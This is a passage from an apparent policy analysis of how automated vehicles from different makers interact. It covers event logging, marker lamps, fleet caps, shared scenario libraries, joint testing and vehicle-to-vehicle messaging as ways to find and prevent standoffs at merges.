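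California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment and receives collision reports. Since July 2026, police there have also been able to issue a notice to a maker whose vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The state could learn of some standoffs this way, such as one that starts with a turn into the wrong lane, but only if an officer sees it. China's delegate told the UN working group that her country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

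### Matching the two sides of an encounter

An investigator needs the logs of both vehicles to understand why they got stuck. EU rules partly meet this need by requiring an ADS to record events such as a collision, the start of an emergency manoeuvre or an aborted lane change, along with the position, time and software version. An authority could use these entries to match two makers' records of the same encounter and to compare software versions.

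The records would often be incomplete. In the merge example, B would record an aborted lane change if it gave up, but A would record nothing unless it started an emergency manoeuvre. The required data don't include the type of vehicle the ADS met. The clocks need only be accurate to within one second, so two logs can disagree by up to two seconds. In the six seconds before B's lane ends, a two-second error could reverse the order in which the vehicles appear to have braked.

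A Japanese proposal would require every vehicle that is driving itself to show a marker lamp at the front and rear, which could make other automated vehicles easier to identify. In surveys in Japan, the UK, the US and Germany, about 70 per cent of people supported a visible distinction between automated and manual driving. An ADS with cameras could use the lamp to count its encounters with automated vehicles, but it would still have to work out who made them. The proposal switches the lamp off on the side where the indicator is flashing, so a merging vehicle would lose part of the signal when other vehicles need it. Human drivers would also see the lamp, and some might use it to choose which cars to cut in front of.

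### Limits on fleet growth

Bishop and colleagues' bootstrapping method uses each period of safe operation to justify a larger one. The EU uses a cruder limit. Its special approval scheme for driverless vehicles, which dates from 2022, allows 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The Commission considers it appropriate to lift this cap for valet parking first. That is sensible because speeds are low, although Waymo's collisions and standoffs in parking lots suggest that automated cars will get in each other's way there.

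The cap applies to each type separately. If one maker's fleet stops growing and five other makers each add a fleet of the same size, the first maker's cars will meet the other makers' cars five times as often as they meet each other, assuming that traffic mixes at random. The first maker's old record will then cover a smaller share of what its cars encounter, even though its own fleet has not grown.

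A better rule would tie fleet growth to encounters between different driving systems. A city might let fleets expand once each pair of systems has had 50,000 encounters with fewer than 12 conflicts. But no maker controls how fast its rivals grow, so an authority would have to coordinate their growth. A limit on the total number of vehicles would also favour whichever company arrived first, and slower growth costs every maker revenue.

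### Shared scenario libraries

Makers could also warn each other about difficult situations through a shared library. Existing libraries listed by GlobalAutoRegs include ADScene, an industrial library that France presented to the UN in January 2024, and a catalogue from the International Telecommunication Union. France's transport ministry also has a list, and DGITM (2025) recommends about ten essential scenarios for all uses, with new ones drawing on experience from the road.

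Governments have been less willing to build a common scenario library for regulation. Germany's delegate recalled in an earlier UN discussion, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that establishing a database was difficult. A Paris workshop in November 2025 began with the idea of a scenario database but moved to an information-sharing tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*. The draft mandate in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI* then barred a planned task force from proposing a regulatory database or catalogue, but still allowed it to work out how countries exchange information that helps others write scenarios. An earlier proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information* included lessons from incident investigations, which would be the most useful part for traffic with vehicles from several makers.

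Trade secrets are one obstacle, because competitors can learn where a system is weak from a scenario that caused it trouble. Removing the maker's name helps little in a city with only two or three fleets. Another obstacle is that a library entry usually describes how the other vehicle moves but not how it would respond, which matters just as much in a merge. An entry might record A holding its speed for four seconds, but B's maker can't learn from it what A would have done if B had braked after two. A's next software update may also change that response.

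### Tests with other makers' vehicles

Simulation with rivals' actual software would show how their vehicles respond. EVITA's experiments used only copies of one system, and commercial makers have published no such test with each other's software. A neutral laboratory could run sealed copies that the makers can't inspect. Even then, a company could learn a lot about a rival's system by watching it drive in thousands of chosen situations, so the laboratory might have to limit what it reports.

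The UN rules also require makers to show that their virtual tests are credible. A maker can't show this for a rival's simulated vehicle without road or track data from the real one. The rival would have to help, and replace its sealed copy after every update.

Track tests need less cooperation from makers if the vehicles are on sale. Ciuffo and colleagues rented the cars for their adaptive cruise control tests. Robotaxis stay in their makers' fleets, but a laboratory could buy a Cybercab once Tesla sells it to private customers. For vehicles that are not on sale, an organiser has to bring the makers together, as DARPA did for its 2007 race.

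Testing for common problems takes a manageable number of runs. With five systems, 15 pairings, ten manoeuvres and 30 runs of each, the total is 4,500 runs, or 375 hours at five minutes per run. A pairing that gets stuck in one in ten merges has a 96 per cent chance of getting stuck at least once in 30 runs. If one maker updates its software, the laboratory has to repeat five pairings, or 1,500 runs. Such tests can find frequent standoffs, but 30 runs without a failure only put the failure rate below about 10 per cent, so they can't be used to assess crashes that happen once in a million encounters.

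Competition law can make companies nervous about testing their systems together. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Joint testing is different, but it could become a problem if makers also agreed on when to release new features or on a safety level that none would try to beat. An independent organiser and published results would reduce this risk.

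### Agreed conventions and messages

A shared convention could prevent the standoff at the merge without makers exchanging software. For example, the vehicle on the main road might go first whenever two automated vehicles are level. The rule would have to be more specific than the assumptions in IEEE 2846. It would also need to fit local driving habits, because a vehicle may not know whether the other one has a human driver who has never heard of the rule.

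If every maker adopts the same rule, every vehicle will have trouble in any situation the rule doesn't fit. The same problem arises if many brands buy one system. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an ADS as a separate unit that a supplier can sell for different vehicles. Its paper says this could reduce repeated assessments, but companies might withhold information from each other and legal responsibility might become unclear. Having fewer different systems would mean fewer pairings to test, but more vehicles would have the same faults.

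Vehicle-to-vehicle messages would let A and B agree on which goes first when they meet. Fletcher and colleagues suggested this after the 2007 race, and ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for intelligent transport, argues that the new UN rules increase the need for fast, reliable connections. In 2021 the European research project ENSEMBLE had trucks from several makers drive in one platoon, a closely spaced line linked by radio. But the EU left the data format for multi-brand platooning out of its 2022 regulation because standardisation was unfinished. Trucks in a platoon also mostly have to coordinate speed and braking, rather than who goes first at a merge.

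Messages help only when both vehicles can send and process them. If 90 per cent of automated vehicles have working, compatible equipment, both vehicles will have it in 81 per cent of encounters. In the other 19 per cent, each system has to drive without messages, which it will have done less often. Makers would also have to agree on what a message commits a vehicle to. If A signals that it will give way and then detects a cyclist behind it, it may be unable to do so, so B still needs enough room to stop.
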